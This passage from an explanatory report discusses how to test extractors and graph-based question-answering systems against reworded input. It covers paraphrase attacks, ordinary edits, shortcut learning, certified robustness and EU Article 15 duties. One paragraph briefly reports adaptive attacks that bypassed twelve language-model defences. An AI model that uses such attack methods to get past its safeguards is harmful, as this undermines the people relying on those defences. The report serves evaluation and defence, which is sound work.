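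They tested their full pipeline, in which several models check one another, only on the conference policies. Scored by meaning, its accuracy fell from 50.0% (19 of 38 sentences) to 42.1% (16 of 38). The 95% interval for this 7.9-point drop ranges from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 5, so the pipeline could be quite sensitive to wording or not sensitive at all. If the pattern held, they would need about 265 sentences to narrow the margin to 5 points either way.

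The pipeline scored only 50% on the original sentences, though it had scored 98.1% on the conference policies in the main evaluation. The paraphrase test used fewer models and newer versions of them, and these changes may have affected accuracy far more than the rewording did.

A wrong rule may do no harm if a later check catches it. Habib and colleagues inserted faults into their graphs to see which ones an automatic verifier would find. It found all 438 structural faults that gave people too much access, such as a permission with no source sentence, but only 69 of 183 faults that widened access in a more plausible way. In one type of plausible fault, a permission to edit a patient's ID number became a permission to edit the whole patient record. The verifier found only 11 of the 120 faults of this type, which were well formed and contradicted nothing else in the graph. Comparing each permission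 with its source sentence caught 114 of the 120, but also sent between 2% and 5% of correct permissions to an expert for review.

The second study, *ARBITRA* (Jin and Shin, 2026), extracts information from reports on computer attacks. Its system lists the techniques that a report describes instead of producing triples. The labels for these techniques come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Three language models propose techniques from the report, then generate arguments for and against any that they didn't all propose. Jin and Shin altered 31 reports in three ways without changing the correct labels.

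| Version of the reports | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 72.2 | 63.5 |
| Sentences describing techniques reworded | 69.6 | 54.5 |
| Claims about other techniques added | 66.2 | 57.6 |
| Passages from unrelated reports added | 65.7 | 55.1 |

Rewording mostly made the system miss techniques. Jin and Shin designed the two kinds of added text to make it report false ones. The added text did lower precision, but it lowered recall by about as much or more, so it evidently also made the system miss real techniques.

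Jin and Shin ran their system five times on the unaltered reports, and the 95% interval for F1 was 63.1 to 66.8. The 9-point loss of recall is therefore probably more than ordinary variation, although they give no such interval for recall or for the altered reports. It's less certain that every technique could still be identified after the rewording. A language model did the rewriting, which was meant to weaken telltale words and tool names, and the main text describes no human check. GPT-5.5, reading each report once, lost only 5 points of recall on the reworded reports, from 56.1 to 51.1, but still found fewer techniques than Jin and Shin's system.

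### Changing the question

When only the question changes, the graph stays the same, so the tester can compare answers without rebuilding it. As a baseline, the tester asks the original question as many times as there are paraphrases.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions, then tested 34 language models on the paraphrases. The models' scores fell significantly, but their ranking stayed fairly stable. An ordinary benchmark may therefore be good enough for choosing between models, but it will probably overestimate how well the chosen model handles questions in users' own words.

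Searching for harmful paraphrases causes more errors. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to reword factual questions so that another model would answer them wrongly. The training rewarded a paraphrase only if a judging model decided that it meant the same as the original. GPT-5 correctly answered 5,437 questions from the SimpleQuestions dataset in their original wording. It got 9.9% of these wrong when given one paraphrase, and 26.0% wrong at least once when given five. If every question had been equally vulnerable and the failures independent, it would have got 41% wrong at least once in five, so the errors seem concentrated in certain questions. Weaker models did far worse. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters failed on 86.7% of its questions at least once in five paraphrases.

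Some of these failures may be ordinary variation between runs, since the main text reports no test in which the models answered the original question several times. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether the paraphrases were equivalent in both training and testing, so the paraphrasing model could have learned to produce changes of meaning that DeepSeek-V3 overlooks, although Yu and colleagues did some further validation.

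Their later experiment suggests that training can make answers more consistent without adding knowledge. They trained another Qwen model on their paraphrases and tested it with eight new paraphrases per question. On SimpleQuestions, the share of questions it answered correctly in every wording rose from 6.1% to 16.9%, while the share it answered correctly in at least one wording fell from 38.3% to 35.4%.

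The models in both studies of paraphrased questions had no knowledge graph. A graph-based system that failed in a similar way could look up the wrong relation, but a tester would have to confirm this by recording which triples the system retrieves for each wording.

Replacing names can help show whether an answer comes from the documents or from the language model's memory. The tester replaces a well-known name, such as Marie Curie, with an unfamiliar one throughout the documents and in the question. If the documents say that the renamed person was born in Warsaw, the system should still answer "Warsaw", but the model can no longer rely on memorized facts about Curie. A large drop in accuracy would suggest that the model's memory had been compensating for errors in the graph, although the extractor might also be handling the new name badly, so the triples need checking as well. Memory may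 have reduced the damage in the GraphRAG study by Wen and colleagues, which used a famous novel and Wikipedia articles. The same edits could do more harm in a company's private documents, which were not in the model's training data.

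## What a test result establishes about a system in use

Suppose the hospital runs its wording test and the attack changes the extractor's label on 20 of the 500 guideline sentences. Two pharmacists confirm that all 20 altered sentences still state the original interaction. The extractor passes because the specification allowed up to 25 changes. The hospital now knows that harmless rewording can make the extractor record the wrong interaction, but it doesn't know whether the other 480 sentences are safe, or how often the extractor will fail when pharmacists make ordinary edits to the guidelines.

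### Successful and failed attacks

The claim under test covers every permitted version of a sentence, so one valid attack that causes an error disproves the claim for that sentence. If the extractor is a language model whose output varies, the error should also recur when the tester repeats the call. A failed attack shows only that one search found no error within a limited number of queries.

A text usually has far too many permitted versions to check them all. The film reviews in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) had a median of 10^31 permitted versions each. The paper's attack kept 60 candidate versions of a review and improved them over 40 rounds, so it tried only a tiny fraction of the permitted versions.

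The hospital can therefore conclude that worst-case accuracy on its 500 sentences is at most 96%. The true figure could be much lower, and a better search might show that. Jia and colleagues mention an earlier group who trained a model to resist character edits found by a fast attack. A slower, more thorough search still fooled the model.

The 96% also comes from a sample of sentences that the extractor originally labelled correctly. As an estimate for all such sentences in the guidelines, it has a margin of error of about 1.7 points.

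### The worst wording and the usual wording

Worst-case accuracy can be very different from accuracy in everyday use. For example, 1,000 sentences might each have 1,000 acceptable rewordings, all equally likely to occur. Extractor A fails on one rewording of every sentence, so its worst-case accuracy is 0% but its everyday accuracy is 99.9%. Extractor B fails on half the rewordings of 100 sentences and on none of the others, so its worst-case accuracy is 90% and its everyday accuracy is 95%.

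| | Worst-case accuracy | Everyday error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor A | 0% | 0.1% |
| Extractor B | 90% | 5% |

A perfect attack would fool A on every sentence and B on one in ten, but B would make 50 times as many errors in ordinary use. A is therefore better unless an opponent is searching for failures, in which case B is safer.

For a sentence x with the correct label y, the everyday error rate is

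Σ P(x′ | x) × [F(x′) ≠ y],

where the sum runs over the possible rewordings x′, P(x′ | x) is the probability that a person writes x′, and the bracket is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. An attack looks for any x′ that makes the bracket equal 1 and ignores how likely it is. Testers rarely know these probabilities, so they can't convert an attack success rate into an everyday error rate.

Successful attacks can still suggest what to look for in the documents a system processes. If an attack shows that the extractor misses interactions worded as "best avoided alongside", the hospital can search its guidelines for that phrase. The failure would be urgent if the phrase appeared in 40 sentences and a low priority if it appeared in none.

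### What ordinary edits do

In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) measured how edits that people had made to Wikipedia for their own reasons affected models that answer questions about a passage. They worked mainly with SQuAD, a standard collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, and searched each article's revision history for edited versions of those paragraphs.

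They kept a pair of versions only if an editor had modified the paragraph, rather than adding or deleting it, and both versions were longer than 500 characters. At least one question also had to have all its accepted answers in the edited version. If a paragraph had several suitable edits, they chose one at random.

The 16 encoder models, all of the BERT type, lost very little performance. On SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the passage can't answer, the largest loss was 1.52% of the original F1 overall and 3.06% on answerable questions. By comparison, the word-level attack by Haq and colleagues reduced the accuracy of six relation extractors by between 67% and 81%. The tasks and models differ, so the ratio between these figures means little, but the contrast is consistent with worst-case wording reducing performance more than typical wording does.

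The selection rules probably made the losses smaller. If an editor replaced "Warsaw" with "the Polish capital", a question with the answer "Warsaw" would drop out of the test, although this is just the kind of rewording that might confuse a model. Many of the edits also changed text unrelated to the question. Wu and colleagues found that the sentence containing the answer was unchanged for 71.5% of the answerable questions that every model still got right, but for only 34.5% of those that at least one model got wrong. The odds that at least one model failed were therefore nearly five times as high when the edit changed that sentence.

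Some edits also turned wrong answers into right ones, so the average combines gains and losses. People checked 210 of the edited passages that had caused failures and could still find the correct answer in 86% of them, so most of the failures were real errors.

### Harder subsets for large language models

Wu and colleagues then built two harder sets from the same source to test large language models. They used only questions on which at least one encoder model had failed. They also ordered the two versions of each paragraph in whichever way produced more encoder failures, so in some pairs the version treated as the original is actually the later one.

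The table compares results for the same language models on all the edited SQuAD 1.1 passages and on the harder subset. Each figure is the change relative to the model's score on the original passages.

| Model | All edited passages | Harder subset |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.89% | −8.62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.38% | −15.61% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.96% | −12.11% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.39% | −13.20% |
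| Falcon 40B | −0.80% | −9.82% |

GPT-4o, a stronger model than any of these, lost 7.79% on the harder subset. The results show that large language models share some of the encoders' weaknesses. The selection favoured questions that were easy before the edit and hard after it, so the results don't estimate everyday losses. People wrote all the text, but the researchers' search for failures made the test partly adversarial.

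Losses are small on SQuAD but not on every task. Wu and colleagues applied ordinary edits to seven other datasets without selecting for encoder failures. Thirteen language models lost an average of 3.89% on a set of yes/no questions and 22.24% on DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic. Part of the loss on DROP may come from edits that changed the correct answer. The selection rules would not exclude a question if an editor updated a number that the answer depends on but the old answer still appeared elsewhere in the passage. The human check covered only SQuAD.

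### Why this is indirect evidence for relation extraction

When a model answers questions about a passage, the question specifies which relation to find, and more than one sentence may contain the answer. A relation extractor usually receives a single sentence, has to choose from dozens of labels, and can be wrong by reporting a relation that isn't there. If an editor rewords that sentence, the extractor has no other text to use.

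Most of the failures on answerable questions followed edits to the sentence with the answer, so an extractor could lose more than 1% to 3% on the sentences that editors change. But most edits to a long document don't change the sentence that states a given relation, which would reduce the effect on the knowledge base as a whole. The study can't show which effect is larger.

The hospital could get direct evidence from the saved versions of its own guidelines. Pharmacists would pick out sentences that someone had reworded without changing the interaction, and the tester would compare the extractor's labels for the old and new wording. Unlike Wu and colleagues, the tester shouldn't require particular words to survive the edit, since the pharmacists can judge whether the interaction is still there.

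### Stability that comes from a shortcut

An extractor can also keep the right label for a bad reason. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis give evidence of this. They asked models whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Then they deleted all the nouns, which makes many pairs difficult or impossible for a person to judge.

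They measured how much of its above-chance performance each model kept:

R = 100 × (s_altered − c) / (s_original − c),

where s is the model's score and c is the score from guessing, which is one third with three labels. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model scored 87.8% on MNLI, a widely used set of such pairs, and had an R of 72 without nouns. It was therefore still right about 73% of the time.

The systems that answered without first reasoning at length all kept 36% to 72% of their above-chance performance on MNLI, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI, whose writers had tried to fool strong models. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute the difference to cues in MNLI. MNLI's writers often used words such as "not" or "never" when asked for a contradiction, so a model can guess the label from the second sentence alone.

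The models might instead have memorised MNLI, which is old and widely available. To rule this out, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026, including 168 that imitated MNLI's style and 148 that avoided its best-known cues. When nouns were removed from the items, all eight large language models kept more of their performance on the MNLI-style items (50% to 75%) than on the items without cues (37% to 57%). The order reversed when everything except nouns and verbs was removed, including "not" and "never". The models couldn't have memorised the new items, so shortcuts are the better explanation.

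The exact percentages are less reliable, because most of the new items were each labeled by only one of the 14 volunteers, and the second sentences without cues were longer. Grok 4.7, a model that reasons before answering, also did not follow the pattern on the older sets. It kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on ANLI, though it answered only 400 items from each set.

A relation extractor can take the equivalent shortcut by guessing the relation from the names, and a test that changes only the wording can't detect this. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis recommend reporting a robustness result alongside results from a test in which the model sees only the second sentence and, where possible, results on newly written items. For relation extraction, a tester could show the model only the two names, as Li, Chen and colleagues did. Suppose the hospital's extractor gives the right label from the drug names alone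 for 300 of the 480 sentences that withstood the attack. Then only the other 180 are good evidence that it can handle rewording.

This is a realistic worry for a medical system. In a further experiment, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the evidence passages from yes/no questions about biomedicine, and the models still kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, most likely because they had already learned the answers. A language model that has learned common drug interactions could label most guideline sentences correctly while making little use of the text, then fail when a guideline departs from common knowledge. The hospital's third test, in which a pharmacist removes or reverses the interaction, could expose this.

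### No failures in 300 cases

To estimate everyday errors, a tester needs a random sample of real queries and someone to check each answer. Suppose the hospital draws 300 queries from its logs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%.

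The upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of cases tested without a failure. After 300 such cases, the hospital can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 1%, but a rate of 1% would mean about 10,000 failures in a million similar queries. Lowering the limit to one failure in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a failure.

The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and that the checker spots every failure. If the checker spots only 80% of failures, the limit rises to about 1.2%. If many of the 300 queries concern the same drug, the set provides less information than 300 unrelated queries would.

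The limit is also an average over all queries. Suppose 1% of them concern drugs that must never be taken together, and the system gets every one of these wrong. A random sample of 300 queries would still have a 4.9% chance of including none of them. A hospital that cares most about these queries should sample them separately.

The average failure rate is irrelevant when someone is trying to make the system fail. If 1% of wordings cause a failure, a person who tries 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one that does, and can then use it repeatedly.

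If an attack fails on all 300 sentences in a test, the result puts an upper limit of about 1% on how often that attack would succeed on similar sentences. This doesn't show that fewer than 1% of everyday queries will fail, because the test sentences are not a random sample of what users ask.

### Certified robustness

For some models, a mathematical proof can cover every version of a sentence that an attacker is allowed to make. *SAFER* (2020) calls a model certified robust on a sentence if it gives the correct label for every version made by replacing words with synonyms from a fixed table.

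Jia and colleagues prove this without checking each sentence. Their method, interval bound propagation, follows these steps:

1. Take the vectors of a word and all its permitted replacements, and record the lowest and highest value in each position. These ranges form a box that contains all the vectors.
2. Repeat this for every word in the sentence.
3. For each layer of the network, calculate the lowest and highest values that its outputs could take, given the ranges from the layer before.
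4. Certify the sentence if the correct label still wins in the worst case.

In a simplified example, each word has a vector of only two numbers, a and b. "Founded" is (0.5, 0.1), "established" is (0.4, 0.4) and "launched" is (0.3, 0.2). The box containing all three runs from 0.3 to 0.5 for a and from 0.1 to 0.4 for b. If "founder of" leads the next label by 2a − b, its smallest lead in the box is 2 × 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2. The lead is always positive, so no choice among the three words can change the label.

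The method can also fail to certify a sentence that is safe. If the lead were 2a − 1.6b, it would be positive for all three words, with a minimum of 0.16 for "established". But the corner of the box at (0.3, 0.4) would give −0.04, and the method can't rule out that corner even though no word has that vector.

Certified accuracy is therefore a lower limit on worst-case accuracy, just as accuracy under attack is an upper limit:

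certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Jia and colleagues calculated both limits for convolutional networks that classified 1,000 film reviews as positive or negative.

| Training | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| With randomly altered reviews added | 0.3% | 35.2% |
| Designed to make certification easier | 74.2% | 75.0% |

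For the second network, the true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from 0.3% to 35.2%. A study that reported only the attack result would have suggested that the network was robust on about a third of the reviews, although robustness was proven for only a few. For the third network, the two limits are nearly equal. Certifying the 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took more than three hours. The training method lowered clean accuracy from 89% to 81% and took two to four times as long.

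### What a synonym list leaves out

A certificate applies to one model, one sentence and one list of replacements. Jia and colleagues allowed up to eight replacements for each word. They took the word's nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors designed to keep opposites apart, then removed any that made the text much less natural. The guarantee doesn't cover other changes that users and editors make, such as a synonym outside the list, a misspelling, an added word or a change from "the writer of" to "was written by".

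A longer list would not necessarily help, because a certificate also depends on every listed replacement preserving the label. If the list allowed "preceded" as a replacement for "caused", a certificate would guarantee that the extractor assigns the same label to both versions of a sentence, even though the labels should differ. Jia and colleagues found a similar problem when they considered treating all neighbouring words as identical. Linking each word to its neighbours, and those to their own neighbours, put 19,122 of 50,000 words into a single group that included both "good" and "terrible".

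Newer methods have the same limitation. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, calculate how far a network's output can move when the input vectors shift by δ:

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Σ M_j |δ_j| + ½ Σ T_jk |δ_j| |δ_k|.

Here M limits how steeply the output can change, and T limits how quickly that steepness can itself change. Training the network to keep both small makes its output more stable. The method works for LSTMs and convolutional networks, but it does not cover attacks that delete words. Bouri and colleagues point out that many certified defences rely on the assumption that the defender knows the attacker's list of synonyms, an assumption they call "often unrealistic".

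The paper's introduction reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on a set of questions sorted by topic. In the results table, however, this figure is accuracy under a particle swarm attack, which takes its synonyms from a different source than the defence does. It is therefore an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, not a certificate. It also covers only texts that the network classified correctly before the attack. Since accuracy without the attack was 63.3%, the network would classify about 57% of all texts correctly under it.

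These studies certify classifiers of reviews, topics and sentence pairs. The method of Jia and colleagues could in principle extend to a small relation extractor that chooses from a fixed list of labels. They left open whether it could give useful limits for models that generate text, such as the language models in GraphRAG.

### What can change after the test

Opponents can change their methods once they know how a system defends itself. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defences for language models with adaptive attacks, redesigned for each defence. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the originally reported success rates were near zero for most of them.

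The system changes too. If the hospital rents its language model, the supplier may replace it without changing its name. Habib and colleagues saw accuracy fall sharply on two of their three sets of policies between versions of a model, so an update can matter more than any rewording. A certificate or a count of cases without failures applies only to the version tested. After an update, the hospital can't add 300 new cases to the 300 old ones and claim a limit of 0.5% on the failure rate, unless it has good reason to think the rate stayed the same.

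New documents can have a similar effect even if the model stays the same. The hospital may start to stock drugs with unfamiliar names, or adopt guidelines from another hospital where pharmacists write in a different style. The original 500 sentences would then no longer be a fair sample of what the extractor reads.

The safeguards around the extractor also affect how much harm an error does. Suppose a pharmacist reviews every new interaction during the trial, and the hospital later drops the review to save time. The extractor's accuracy stays the same, but its errors now reach the staff. Removing the links from answers to source passages would also make errors harder to spot. Adding a safeguard may reduce harm, but it can also introduce errors, as when a spelling checker wrongly changes a rare drug name.

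The hospital should therefore record the model version, instructions, settings and safeguards with each result. After every update, it can rerun the sentences that caused errors in the old version, along with unaltered ones, with little effort. A rise in errors would be a clear warning. If the errors disappear, the hospital still needs to search for new ones, because the new version may fail on different sentences.

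### What EU law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this.

The article has separate rules for accidents and attacks. Under the first, systems must be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. This would presumably cover a pharmacist's harmless rewording. Under the second, systems must withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to exploit their weaknesses. Where appropriate, the measures must address adversarial examples, which the article describes as inputs designed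 to cause a model to make a mistake. It's less clear how the second rule would apply to the supplier who words a penalty clause to mislead the extractor, since the supplier has permission to write the contract.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't prescribe a test or set a maximum attack success rate, so no adversarial test score can currently prove that a system complies. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in the provisions and hope to inform the standards that will add the missing detail.

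As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among these uses. Leaseurope, the leasing industry federation, reports that the date for high-risk systems embedded in products is 2 August 2028. The hospital's system would have to comply only if it falls into one of these groups, for example as part of a medical device.

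The amendments in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, do not change the wording of Article 15. They confirm that complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, is a simpler way to meet the article's cybersecurity requirements. A recital published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, limits this to requirements that the product's declaration of conformity covers. The duties on accuracy and robustness still apply.

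### Matching claims to evidence

The table sets out what a tester needs to support common claims about a system, and how much of that evidence attacks can provide.

| Claim | Evidence needed | What attacks alone supply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewording can fool the extractor | One altered sentence that people confirm as valid, and an error that recurs | The sentence and the error, but not the human check |
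| No replacement on a fixed list can change the label of a given sentence | A certificate, or a check of every permitted version | A disproof if an attack succeeds; otherwise no answer |
| Worst-case accuracy on the tested sentences is at most 96% | Valid successes on at least 4% of the sentences | The successes, but not the human check |
| Fewer than 1% of everyday queries fail | About 300 random real queries, all checked, with no failures | No estimate, only ideas about which failures to look for |
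| Ordinary edits to documents rarely cause errors | Real edits from the system's own documents, with labels before and after | Examples of possible errors, but not their frequency |
| The extractor reads the relation from the sentence | Sentences with a changed relation, a test with only the names visible, and newly written sentences | Evidence against the claim if a valid edit changes the label; stability alone is weak support |
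| A wrong triple leads to wrong answers | A test of the whole system, compared with rebuilds from unaltered text | Nothing, unless the tester follows the error through to the answer |
| A skilled opponent can't fool the system | Repeated adaptive attacks with all the safeguards in place, which can support the claim but never prove it | A disproof if an attack succeeds; otherwise support limited to the methods and effort used |
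| The result still holds after an update | A new search and a new random sample on the updated system | Half of this, if the tester runs the search again |
| The system complies with Article 15 | Evidence on accuracy, faults, security and performance over time, judged under the law | Some of the evidence on adversarial examples |
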